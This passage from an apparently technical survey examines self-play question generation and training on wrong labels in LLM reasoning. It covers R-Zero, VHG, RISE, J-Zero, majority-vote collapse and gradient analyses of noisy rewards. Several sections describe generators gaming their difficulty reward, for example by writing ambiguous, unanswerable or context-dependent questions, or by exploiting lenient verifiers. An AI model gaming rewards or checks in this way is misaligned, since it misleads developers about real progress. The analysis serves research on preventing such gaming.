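Both audits found a steep decline, but the two rows aren't directly comparable because the auditors and the questions were different. The GPT-4o figures cover questions that had passed the filter, and the paper doesn't specify whether the Gemini figures do too. The 14-point gap after the third iteration is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Nobody checked either auditor's answers by hand, so there is no good reason to prefer one row to the other.

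The figures also don't measure how many questions were well-posed. An auditor that answers 10 to the question about natural numbers will agree with R-Zero's label about half the time, and the pair will then count as correct even though the question is ambiguous.

The questions probably did get harder from one set to the next, as Huang and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4o audit, but by less than the audit figures suggest. The solver from the first iteration matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first set, 53% of the second and 47% of the third. A growing share of invalid questions would also reduce agreement, and the untrained model's scores of 48%, 52.5% and 44% show no steady trend.

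### Why performance later declined

In the run that Gemini audited, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.12 after the third iteration to 46.52 after the fourth, which was still better than before training. Smaller models declined sooner, and one with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first iteration.

Huang and colleagues found no single level of label accuracy at which performance starts to fall. The smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. At each stage, the three models they compared had label accuracies within about 3.5 points of each other, so worsening labels alone can't explain why one model declined two iterations before another.

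They suggest that training only on a model's own output may also reduce its variety and amplify its biases. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and wrong labels could still contribute to the harm. A small model may tolerate fewer errors than a large one. The share of wrong labels also doesn't fully measure the harm, because errors that push the model in different directions may partly cancel out.

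Keeping the generator and solver separate helped. When a single model both wrote and solved the problems, only 63.4% of its labels were correct after the first iteration and 32.6% after the third. Its mathematics score also fell from the first iteration on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Rewarding only verified problems

Lai and colleagues add a third party to the game. In their system, VHG, the generator writes a problem and a reference answer, and a verifier accepts or rejects the pair. The generator's reward is

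$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{pass rate} & \text{if the verifier accepts the pair} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The solver's failures therefore count as evidence of difficulty only after the pair has passed a check. For a few typical cases, with ten attempts each and a verifier that makes no mistakes, the rewards compare as follows:

| Problem and attempts | One minus pass rate | R-Zero | VHG |
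|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, nine attempts correct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Valid, five correct, the rest all different | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Valid, none correct, all different | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Two readings, five attempts each | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong reference answer, all attempts correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictory conditions, all answers different | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

R-Zero gives a very hard valid problem the same low reward as a contradictory one, whereas VHG can reward the valid problem without rewarding the contradictory one. Lai and colleagues train the solver on accepted problems with a pass rate between 10% and 90%.

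The method has two versions. One checks integrals exactly, by differentiation, and the other covers general mathematics and relies on language models as judges. A simple program first rejects malformed output and near-copies of existing problems. DeepSeek V3.2 then judges whether the problem is well-posed and the solution correct, and its verdicts determine the generator's reward. A second judge, GPT-5.4, checks the problems again before the solver trains on them.

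In the exact version, the share of valid pairs rose from 30.6% at the start of the generator's training to 65.2% after 50 steps and 75.5% after 200. The valid problems became slightly easier in the first 50 steps, as the solver's pass rate on them rose from 36.2% to 42.0%, but the pass rate then fell to 17.6% by step 200. The generator learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones, which makes sense because it got no reward for a hard problem that the verifier rejected. These percentages apply only to integrals, and there is no equivalent exact measurement for general mathematics.

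The table gives the solver's average accuracy in percent. The first two columns cover the two levels of AntiderivBench, a benchmark based on an integration contest, and the third covers a collection of integrals from textbooks and websites. The last column covers eight general mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Integrals, competition | Integrals, qualifier | Integrals, textbook and web | General mathematics |
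|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 |
| R-Zero, best iteration overall | 30.7 | 62.8 | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| VHG | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 69.0 |

R-Zero did worse than GRPO without self-play in every column, so training a model on problems it generates doesn't always help. VHG did better than both. Its advantage over plain GRPO was large for integrals but only 1.4 points in general mathematics, where the verifier was a language model. The general version also trained for only one iteration, compared with three for integrals.

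It is unclear how much of this is due to the verifier, because VHG starts from existing problems and from examples written by a stronger model, while R-Zero starts from nothing. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they compare complete systems. A cleaner test would train the same generator with and without the verifier's check.

A verifier also can't ensure that a problem is difficult for the right reason. One accepted problem, which none of the solver's sampled attempts got right, concerns a triangle with sides *a* and *b* opposite the angles *A* and *B*. The original problem gave two trigonometric conditions and asked for

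$$\tan\frac{A-B}{2}\,\tan\frac{C}{2}$$

The generator added the condition that *a*/13 = *b*/15. By the law of tangents, the requested quantity is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so the new condition immediately gives −1/14. The problem is valid, but the new condition made it easier for anyone who knows the law.

### How reliable the verifier has to be

Suppose the verifier accepts valid pairs at a rate *t* and invalid pairs at a rate *f*. The solver never matches the reference answer of a certain kind of invalid pair, so each accepted one earns 1 and the average reward is *f*. A valid pair with a pass rate of *p* earns 1 − *p* if the verifier accepts it, which makes its average reward *t*(1 − *p*). The invalid pair therefore pays more whenever

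$$f > t(1 - p)$$

If the verifier accepts 90% of valid pairs and the solver gets 70% of its attempts right, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A generator that can choose between the two kinds of pair will then earn more from invalid ones if the verifier accepts more than 27% of them. With the same *t*, the threshold changes with the pass rate:

| Solver's pass rate on valid problems | Share of invalid pairs accepted above which they pay more |
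|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 90% | 9% |

If the generator can write hard valid problems, even a mediocre verifier is enough to make them earn more reward than invalid ones. As the solver improves, the reward for valid problems shrinks unless the generator learns to write harder ones at the same pace. A verifier that was good enough at the start of training may then fail to keep invalid problems from earning more.

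False rejections also reduce the reward for valid problems, so a verifier that accepts only 45% of valid problems halves every threshold in the table. Verifiers may be especially likely to reject the hardest valid problems, as the solvability filter in *FLAMES* did, even though the reward is meant to encourage those problems.

The average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of one kind of invalid pair, which makes up a tenth of all invalid pairs, and 2% of the rest. Its average false acceptance rate is 9.8%, far below the threshold of 27%. Yet pairs of that kind receive an average reward of 0.8, more than any valid problem with a pass rate above about 11%. Training therefore makes that kind more common, which raises the average rate. A developer who measures the verifier's errors before training may badly underestimate how many invalid pairs it will accept later.

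Invalid pairs earn the most reward when the verifier accepts them but the solver fails to match the reference answer. If the verifier and solver both make the same unstated assumption as the generator, the solver will often match that answer and the reward will be small. But a judge that reads the generator's worked solution may accept a plausible mistake that the solver, which sees only the question, never makes. Lai and colleagues' judge reads the solution, and they acknowledge that it can accept subtle errors, underspecified problems and other products of reward hacking.

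### Penalties for invalid questions

In *Search Self-play*, an attempt to penalize the generator for invalid questions went badly wrong. The generator receives an answer, searches for documents about it and writes a question with that answer. To check the question, the system gives a solver the documents that the generator found, and the solver has to reach the original answer without searching. The generator's reward is then one minus the solver's pass rate in ordinary attempts, in which the solver has to do its own searching.

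A question that fails the check normally gets a reward of zero. Under this rule, the share of questions that passed rose from almost zero to about 50% during training. When Lu and colleagues instead gave failed questions a reward of −0.1, the share that passed fell towards zero.

The likely cause is REINFORCE, the algorithm they used to train the generator, with one question per prompt. REINFORCE multiplies each change to the model by the reward. A reward of zero leaves the model unchanged, while a negative reward makes the failed question less probable but gives no information about what to write instead. Most alternatives are also invalid, so the output became more random and failed more often, which brought more penalties. Meanwhile, the solver's score rose because it was practicing on the same old questions. A developer who watched only that score would have thought training was going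 well.

This doesn't rule out penalties in other systems. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each question's reward, so a question that earns zero is already penalized if others in its group earn more.

The check raised the solver's average score from 49.5% to 58.5% on three benchmarks of general questions, and from 36.7% to 38.2% on four that require several steps of searching. But the generator could exploit the check by writing questions that made sense only alongside the documents it had found. For example, after finding five biographies, it could ask which person was born earliest without naming the five.

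To make this harder, Lu and colleagues mixed four unrelated documents into the check, which raised the averages to 60.0% and 41.6%. An unrelated biography, for example, might contain an earlier date of birth and lead the solver to the wrong person. Adding seven documents lowered the averages to 57.8% and 35.9%, probably because the extra text led the solver to reject good questions.

### A bonus for valid questions

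*RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same incentive in models that answer questions about images. The generator's reward is highest when the solver's answers agree about half the time, and it learned to achieve this by asking for estimates of quantities that nobody could determine from a single picture. Without quality control, eventually fewer than 10% of the generated questions were both valid and correctly labeled.

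They address this with a supervisor, which is the current solver with a different prompt. It judges whether each question is valid, and later whether the majority answer is correct. If *c* is the agreement rate, the generator's reward is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*, plus 0.2 if the supervisor judges the question valid. A further bonus rewards question types that have recently been rare.

Acceptance adds 0.2 to the reward but is not required, so an invalid question can still earn more than a valid one. Without the bonus for rare types, a rejected question with evenly divided answers earns 0.5, while an accepted question with 90% agreement earns 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The supervisor can still remove the rejected question before the solver trains on it, but the generator has already been rewarded for writing it.

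The team tested the supervisor under two schedules, with the generator and solver taking turns every five or every 20 training steps. The scores are averages on seven benchmarks, without the bonus for rare types. The model scored 48.17 before training.

| Schedule | Supervisor | After 20 steps | After 40 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 steps | No | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
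| Every 5 steps | Yes | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Every 20 steps | No | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Every 20 steps | Yes | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |

Without the supervisor, training on the faster schedule left the model worse than it started. On the slower schedule, the supervisor made less than a point of difference. Faster feedback apparently also gives the generator more chances to exploit a flawed reward. The experiment removes the supervisor from both the reward and the filter, so it doesn't show which of the supervisor's two roles prevented the collapse.

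Xu and colleagues also used a stronger model to measure the supervisor's errors. The supervisor caught about 90% of the bad samples, and about 70% of the samples it flagged were actually bad. If half of all samples were bad, it would accept about 10% of the bad ones and 61% of the good ones. If VHG's reward used a verifier with these rates, it would favor valid problems over invalid ones until the solver's pass rate on the valid ones reached about 84%. The supervisor's accuracy also didn't clearly worsen during training, which is some evidence that the generator hadn't learned to produce bad samples that the supervisor would accept.

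### Human examples, consistency and a judge that learns

Another approach is to keep R-Zero's reward and give the generator better models to imitate. In R-Few, the system described by Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the generator sees up to five human-labeled examples each time it writes a question. The examples are a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a dataset of about 232,000 items, and the solver trains on them as well. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning:

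| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better with 5% of the human data than General-Reasoner did with all of it. We can't tell from these scores whether the generator wrote more valid questions, because the solver also benefited directly from the human examples. The generator still earns the maximum reward for a question with two equally popular readings. Yu and colleagues describe an extra term that would reward similarity to human problems, but it doesn't appear in their printed formula for the reward.

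Lai and colleagues describe MathSmith, which trains a generator to write harder problems under constraints on their structure and on the consistency of their answers. Requiring consistent answers should discourage ambiguous questions, but like any check based on agreement, it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

The most durable improvement comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026), which trains a judge alongside the generator and solver. The judge scores the solver's responses, and the generator gets a higher reward when those scores are low. To avoid training the judge on its own judgments, *J-Zero* uses pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, it assumes that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

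J-Zero kept improving for at least ten iterations, while R-Zero and another self-play system declined after two. This suggests that self-play doesn't have to lead to the decline seen in R-Zero. But J-Zero's judge scores responses without checking whether the question is valid. If a question has no good answer, the solver's responses may well score badly, which would earn the generator a high reward.

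## What wrong answers do to training

No filter catches every invalid pair, so a solver will sometimes train on a wrong reference answer. Some researchers report that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from correct ones, while others report that accuracy drops when even 10% are wrong. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error, and a single GRPO group is enough to show why the kind matters.

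### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a solver makes eight attempts to count the perfect-square divisors of 10!, and the reference answer is 60 instead of 30. The effect depends on how many attempts answer 60:

| Attempts that answer 60 | Advantage of each of these | Advantage of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
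| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If none of the eight attempts answers 60, the problem wastes computation but doesn't train the solver toward the wrong answer. If one attempt answers 60, training strongly reinforces it and slightly discourages the other seven, even if all of them are correct. If seven attempts answer 60, the only correct attempt gets the largest penalty. If all eight answer 60, there is again no training signal, so the problem neither strengthens nor corrects the mistake.

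When 30 and 60 are the only answers in the group, the wrong label reverses every advantage the right label would have given. A wrong label does less damage when the attempts give many different answers. Suppose two attempts answer 60, one answers 30 and the other five each give a different wrong answer. Those five score 0 under either label, so five of the eight rewards are right even though the label is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case of training on majority votes in which only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

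Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it and active if the model sometimes does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the correct answers with wrong labels. The inactive labels were text the model was unlikely to write, and the active labels were wrong answers from the model's own attempts during training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8% before training.

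| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, the model could learn from only 80 problems, yet it improved by more than 11 points. Part of that gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, which takes few examples. With 90% active labels, the model ended up worse than before training.

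Training with either kind of label gave similarly poor results when 30% to 70% of the labels were wrong. This is odd if one kind misleads the model and the other only wastes data. However, the difference was larger on three benchmarks outside mathematics (57.2% against 49.1% when half the labels were wrong). The paper gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

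### Evidence that models tolerate wrong answers

The early evidence that some wrong solutions do little harm in training comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) had a large Llama model write solutions to about 6,500 problems from MATH, then fine-tuned a much smaller model on those solutions. They first tried to remove solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Four filters each discarded between 6% and 12% of the data, but the smaller model's accuracy stayed between 43.0% and 43.8%, compared with 43.6% without filtering. However, the filters were imprecise, and only about 60% of the 20 flagged solutions the team read were actually wrong.

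So they added errors on purpose, either by mixing in solutions with wrong final answers or by shuffling correct solutions so that some were paired with unrelated questions. With at least 256,000 examples, the model lost little or no accuracy when up to 20% of the solutions were bad. It did well even with 40% of the solutions attached to the wrong questions. The team concluded that extensive filtering has limited value for fine-tuning, then built a dataset of 14 million question-solution pairs, where majority vote determined the answers to the generated questions.

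Another result from Toshniwal and colleagues suggests that the source of the errors matters. With the same number of solutions for each question, the small model reached 37.9% after training on the large model's solutions but only 30.1% after training on its own. They suspect that the small model more often reached right answers by wrong reasoning. If so, occasional mistakes from a stronger model may harm a model less than frequent mistakes of its own.

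In 2025, two groups claimed that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could do nearly as well with many incorrect labels or rewards as with correct ones. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues trained a model on labels that were supposedly all incorrect, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what the same model achieved with correct labels. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, so that correct attempts scored 0 and incorrect ones scored 1. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct.

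The second result is less surprising than it looks. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong attempts that get a reward and $\rho^-$ the share of correct attempts that don't. If the errors are random, they multiply the average learning signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Reversing 40% of the rewards gives *J* = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The signal is a fifth as strong, but on average it still favors correct answers, because they are rewarded on 60% of the questions and wrong answers on the other 40%. At 50% the two effects cancel, and the model in Lv and colleagues' experiment stopped learning at that level.

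*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this analysis and tests it on Python programming tasks, where faulty tests are common. The analysis predicts that training makes the model worse when *J* is negative. The results broadly matched the analysis, but rewarding wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same *J*. With *J* at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false rewards and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

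Random errors still hurt results, because a weaker signal takes longer to learn from and most developers train for a fixed time. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, the losses from random errors range from almost nothing to 30.7 points. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered one model's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30%, although *J* was still 0.4, a value at which the formula predicts only slower learning.

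### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang doubted that all the labels in Shao and colleagues' experiment were incorrect. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the answer key of the DeepScaleR collection. Zhu and Kang read 20 and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several acceptable answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers failed to match equivalent answers written in different forms.

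To clean the whole set, the team had GPT-5 Pro list every acceptable answer to each problem. A program compared each supposedly wrong label with the list, and GPT-5 judged whether any label that didn't match was still equivalent to a listed answer. If GPT-5 Pro listed an incorrect answer, the team could lose a usable wrong label, but GPT-5 Pro could make a correct label pass as wrong only by leaving that answer off the list. The process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. A final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes in GPT-5's judgments.

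They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on the AIME and 8.5 lower on the AMC than when it was trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training on wrong labels still improved on the untrained model, but apparently only by teaching it the format.

Wrong labels lowered the model's scores at every proportion tested. The average drop across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The model's responses also became shorter, falling on AIME problems from 1,343 tokens after training on correct labels to 932 after training on wrong ones.

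Zhu and Kang also measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts, and found damage that doesn't show up in single-attempt accuracy. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model only at *k* = 1. With more attempts it fell up to 6.1 points behind, so it had lost the ability to solve some problems that the untrained model could solve in a few tries. This is probably because the wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, while its attempts became less varied.

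Random labels did even more harm. Zhu and Kang assigned each problem a random integer from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results for inactive labels, because a random integer will rarely match any attempt. One possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A lone accidental match in a group of 16 therefore gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone correct answer would, and with random labels nearly all the training signal comes from such matches. Yang and colleagues always kept at least 10% of the labels correct, which may have been enough to outweigh the accidental matches. Neither team tested this explanation.

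Several research groups have proposed changes to GRPO that should make it less sensitive to errors. Zhu and Kang tried five of them with half the labels wrong, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO. One corrects the rewards for a known error rate, but it failed even with the true rate, perhaps because it assumes that errors occur at random, whereas these errors depended on the question.

Their last experiment used errors that people had made in BIRD, a standard collection of Text2SQL problems, in which a model translates an English question into a database query. They examined 600 of its training examples and had to correct 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Training on the original version led to scores 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a benchmark whose own errors other researchers had corrected.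 So the harm extends to large models, tasks outside mathematics and mistakes made by people.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

If increasing the share of wrong labels always lowers accuracy, it is puzzling that majority-vote training works at all. In the main experiment of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), only about a third of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet training on them improved the model. The paper's explanation is that a model learns from multiple problems at once.

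Each problem in a batch contributes a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make the rewarded attempts at that problem more probable. GRPO adds up the gradients and applies the total. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of ordinary size, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from the other problems' gradients. In the first batch, they examined 76 problems with wrong majority answers, and the total update still made correct answers more probable on 82% of them.

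A gradient is a vector, so it has a length and a direction. Let $G_{\text{correct}}$ be the update that correct labels would produce and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one that majority votes produce. Then

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - \beta)\,G_{\text{correct}} + E_\perp$$

where $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the correct update. The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the part of the correct update that is missing. If it is 0.4, the model moves 60% as far in the right direction, much as if it had a lower learning rate. The misdirection is the length of the sideways part relative to the correct update:

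$$R_\perp = \frac{\lVert E_\perp \rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{correct}} \rVert}$$

Random reversals of rewards mainly shrink the expected update. Wilson and colleagues prove that if each reward has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, the expected update is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{correct}}$, which points in exactly the right direction as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is also the value of *J* when both kinds of reward are reversed at the rate $\varepsilon$.

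The misdirection depends on how the errors add up. Take *B* vectors of typical length *s*, and let $\rho$ measure how far they point the same way on average (0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical). The squared length of their sum is

$$B s^2 \left(1 + (B - 1)\rho\right)$$

If the vectors are unrelated, the sum grows only with the square root of *B*, because they partly cancel. If they share a direction, even weakly, the sum eventually grows in proportion to *B*. Applying this both to the errors and to the correct gradients gives the formula for misdirection:

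$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

Here *B* is the number of problems in one update, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with wrong labels. A typical correct gradient has length $s_g$, and a typical sideways error has length $s_e$. The alignment of the correct gradients is $\rho_g$, and the alignment of the errors is $\rho_e$.

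### An update with 20% wrong labels

For an example, suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong and that errors and correct gradients have the same typical length. Let the correct gradients have an alignment of 0.022, the value that Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with correct majority answers. With 10,000 problems in the update and unrelated errors, the formula gives

$$R_\perp = \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.022}} \approx 0.03$$

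If the errors are instead as aligned as the correct gradients, it gives

$$R_\perp = \sqrt{0.2 \times \frac{1 + 1{,}999 \times 0.022}{1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.022}} \approx 0.20$$

Without shrinkage, these figures correspond to updates that point about 2° and 11° away from the right direction. The result for other batch sizes is:

| Problems in the update | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, errors as aligned as the signal |
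|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 |

Coherent errors are errors that push training in the same direction across many problems. They misdirect an update however large the batch is, whereas unrelated errors cancel in a large enough batch, even if most of the labels are wrong. At 256 problems, the batch size that Wilson and colleagues used, the two kinds of error don't differ by much in their effect on a single update. But the difference can build up over many updates, because unrelated errors push in a new direction each time, while coherent errors may keep pushing in the same one.

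The errors in majority votes were almost completely incoherent. Their alignment at the start of training was at most 0.0004, about what a random reward would produce. Wilson and colleagues estimated the cosine between the expected majority-vote update and the expected correct update on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and the estimate was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

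That comparison leaves out problems on which all of the solver's attempts were right or all were wrong, because correct labels give no update there, although majority votes often do. Including these problems raised the misdirection on the main model from 0.43 to 0.75, though the estimated cosine for a very large batch stayed close to 1. Very hard and invalid problems are likely to have no correct attempts, so misdirection may be higher than the main figures in a pipeline that favors difficult problems.

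### Random errors and a shared rule

To separate the rate of errors from their coherence, Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of correct rewards in two ways. One chose the attempts at random. The other used a rule that was the same for every problem, and marked the longest correct attempts wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the correct update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

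| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The estimated cosine can exceed 1, unlike a true cosine, because it is a ratio of noisy estimates. With 20% of the rewards reversed at random, the update kept its direction. When a rule that rewards brevity reversed the same percentage, the update pointed about 73° away from that direction, and at 30% it pointed slightly backwards. The rule favors brevity on every problem, so its errors add up. At 20%, they were more than five times as aligned as the correct gradients.

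The experiment reversed the rewards of individual attempts, whereas a wrong reference answer rewards one particular wrong answer and rejects everything else. The experiment also measured updates without training a model on them. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs that suggest the same conclusion. In one set of arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar fault took effect only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

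The mistakes in a generated dataset could easily follow a consistent pattern. If one generator writes all the problems and habitually drops fractions or counts 0 as a natural number, that habit will produce wrong labels throughout the set. A faulty template would have the same effect. Wilson and colleagues used existing mathematics problems, where each wrong majority answer seems to have been specific to its problem, so their result may not carry over to problems written by a single generator.

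Even with incoherent errors, training on majority votes worked less well than training on correct labels. After 20 training steps, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the majority of 64 attempts was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. Doubling the number of problems per update didn't close the gap. The gap may partly exist because the errors in successive updates were slightly related, with an average cosine of 0.03, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. These runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model.

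### Collapse under majority-vote training

Longer training on majority votes can do much more harm. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on a benchmark's questions without its answers. In one run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct made 240 passes through the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Almost none of its majority answers were correct, but agreement among its attempts rose throughout training to nearly 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

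This collapse reinforces itself. When a wrong answer wins the vote, the model is rewarded for it and gives it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Agreement among the attempts rises, which looks like progress to a developer who has no answer key. The process stops only when all the attempts agree, which makes the advantages zero. By then the model no longer produces the correct answers that could have changed the vote.

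All four training methods that Wang and colleagues compared collapsed on these problems, but the model had solved only 0.8% of attempts at the start, so it had little accuracy to lose. The same model's result on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, is more worrying. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered its accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing among ten options would give. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 72.4% to 76.1%. Majority voting seems to help models that are already right most of the time, but to greatly reduce the accuracy of some that aren't.

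Collapse also occurs with larger training sets. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which every reward based only on the model's own output eventually failed. The most stable settings lasted roughly 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. R-Zero's labels also became less accurate with each iteration before its performance declined, although the drop in label accuracy alone didn't explain the timing of the decline.

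These failures are compatible with the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues observed. Their runs were short, and they warn that errors may accumulate when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. The AIME run returned to the same problems 240 times, with only 24 problems per batch, which is too few for errors to cancel much. The model also almost never found a correct answer, so there was little correct signal to outweigh the errors.

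Yang and colleagues use votes more cautiously. They start from labels of unknown quality and replace a label with the majority answer only if agreement on that answer has been rising and it has been the most common majority answer so far. With half the labels wrong and active, this raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9%, and more than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct. But the method relies on the correct answer starting out more probable than the wrong label. In the AIME collapse, agreement rose steadily on wrong answers, so they could have met both conditions.

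Outside evidence is a better safeguard. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, training only on majority answers that passed a check with a Lean proof gave an average score of 35.40 on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 from training on correct labels.

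### How far the findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the dispute by separating random errors from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Lv and colleagues found random errors tolerable up to a point, while Zhu and Kang found a steady loss from wrong labels that follow the model's mistakes. The results are compatible, and errors in a pipeline that takes its labels from a model should be more like the ones Zhu and Kang studied.

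Zhu and Kang's results are harder to reconcile with those of Wilson and colleagues, since both studies used wrong answers from the models themselves. Shrinkage may explain part of the difference. When every label is wrong, almost none of the correct update remains, and it doesn't matter whether the errors cancel. When 10% are wrong, most of the correct update remains, and the loss was only 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang also trained on the same problems three times, which gives errors more chance to accumulate. They didn't measure how coherent their errors were, so this is a conjecture.

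The results from supervised fine-tuning, including those for SPARQ's harder, noisier problems, may not carry over to RLVR. In RLVR, a wrong reference answer gives the solver no correct steps to imitate and can penalize attempts that contain correct steps.

The choice of models limits all of this evidence. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. The Qwen model may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. An apparent tolerance for bad labels on an old benchmark may therefore be partly due to memorization.

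The main mathematical experiments also provide little evidence about ill-posed problems, because they attach wrong answers to existing benchmark problems, most of which have a correct answer that the researchers could restore. Zhu and Kang even removed labels that were acceptable alternatives to the listed answer, although such labels would reveal underdetermined questions. The Text2SQL errors are more relevant, since many of them arise from ambiguous language, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of unclear questions from that of wrong queries.

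An ill-posed problem may do a different kind of harm. If the erased-number problem without its starting number has 37 as its reference answer, training rewards an attempt that silently assumes 18 numbers on the board and penalizes one that points out the missing condition. Other underdetermined problems, whatever their subject, would reward the same habit of filling in missing conditions, so the errors could be consistent even if the wrong answers had nothing in common.

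## What ill-posed problems teach a model to do

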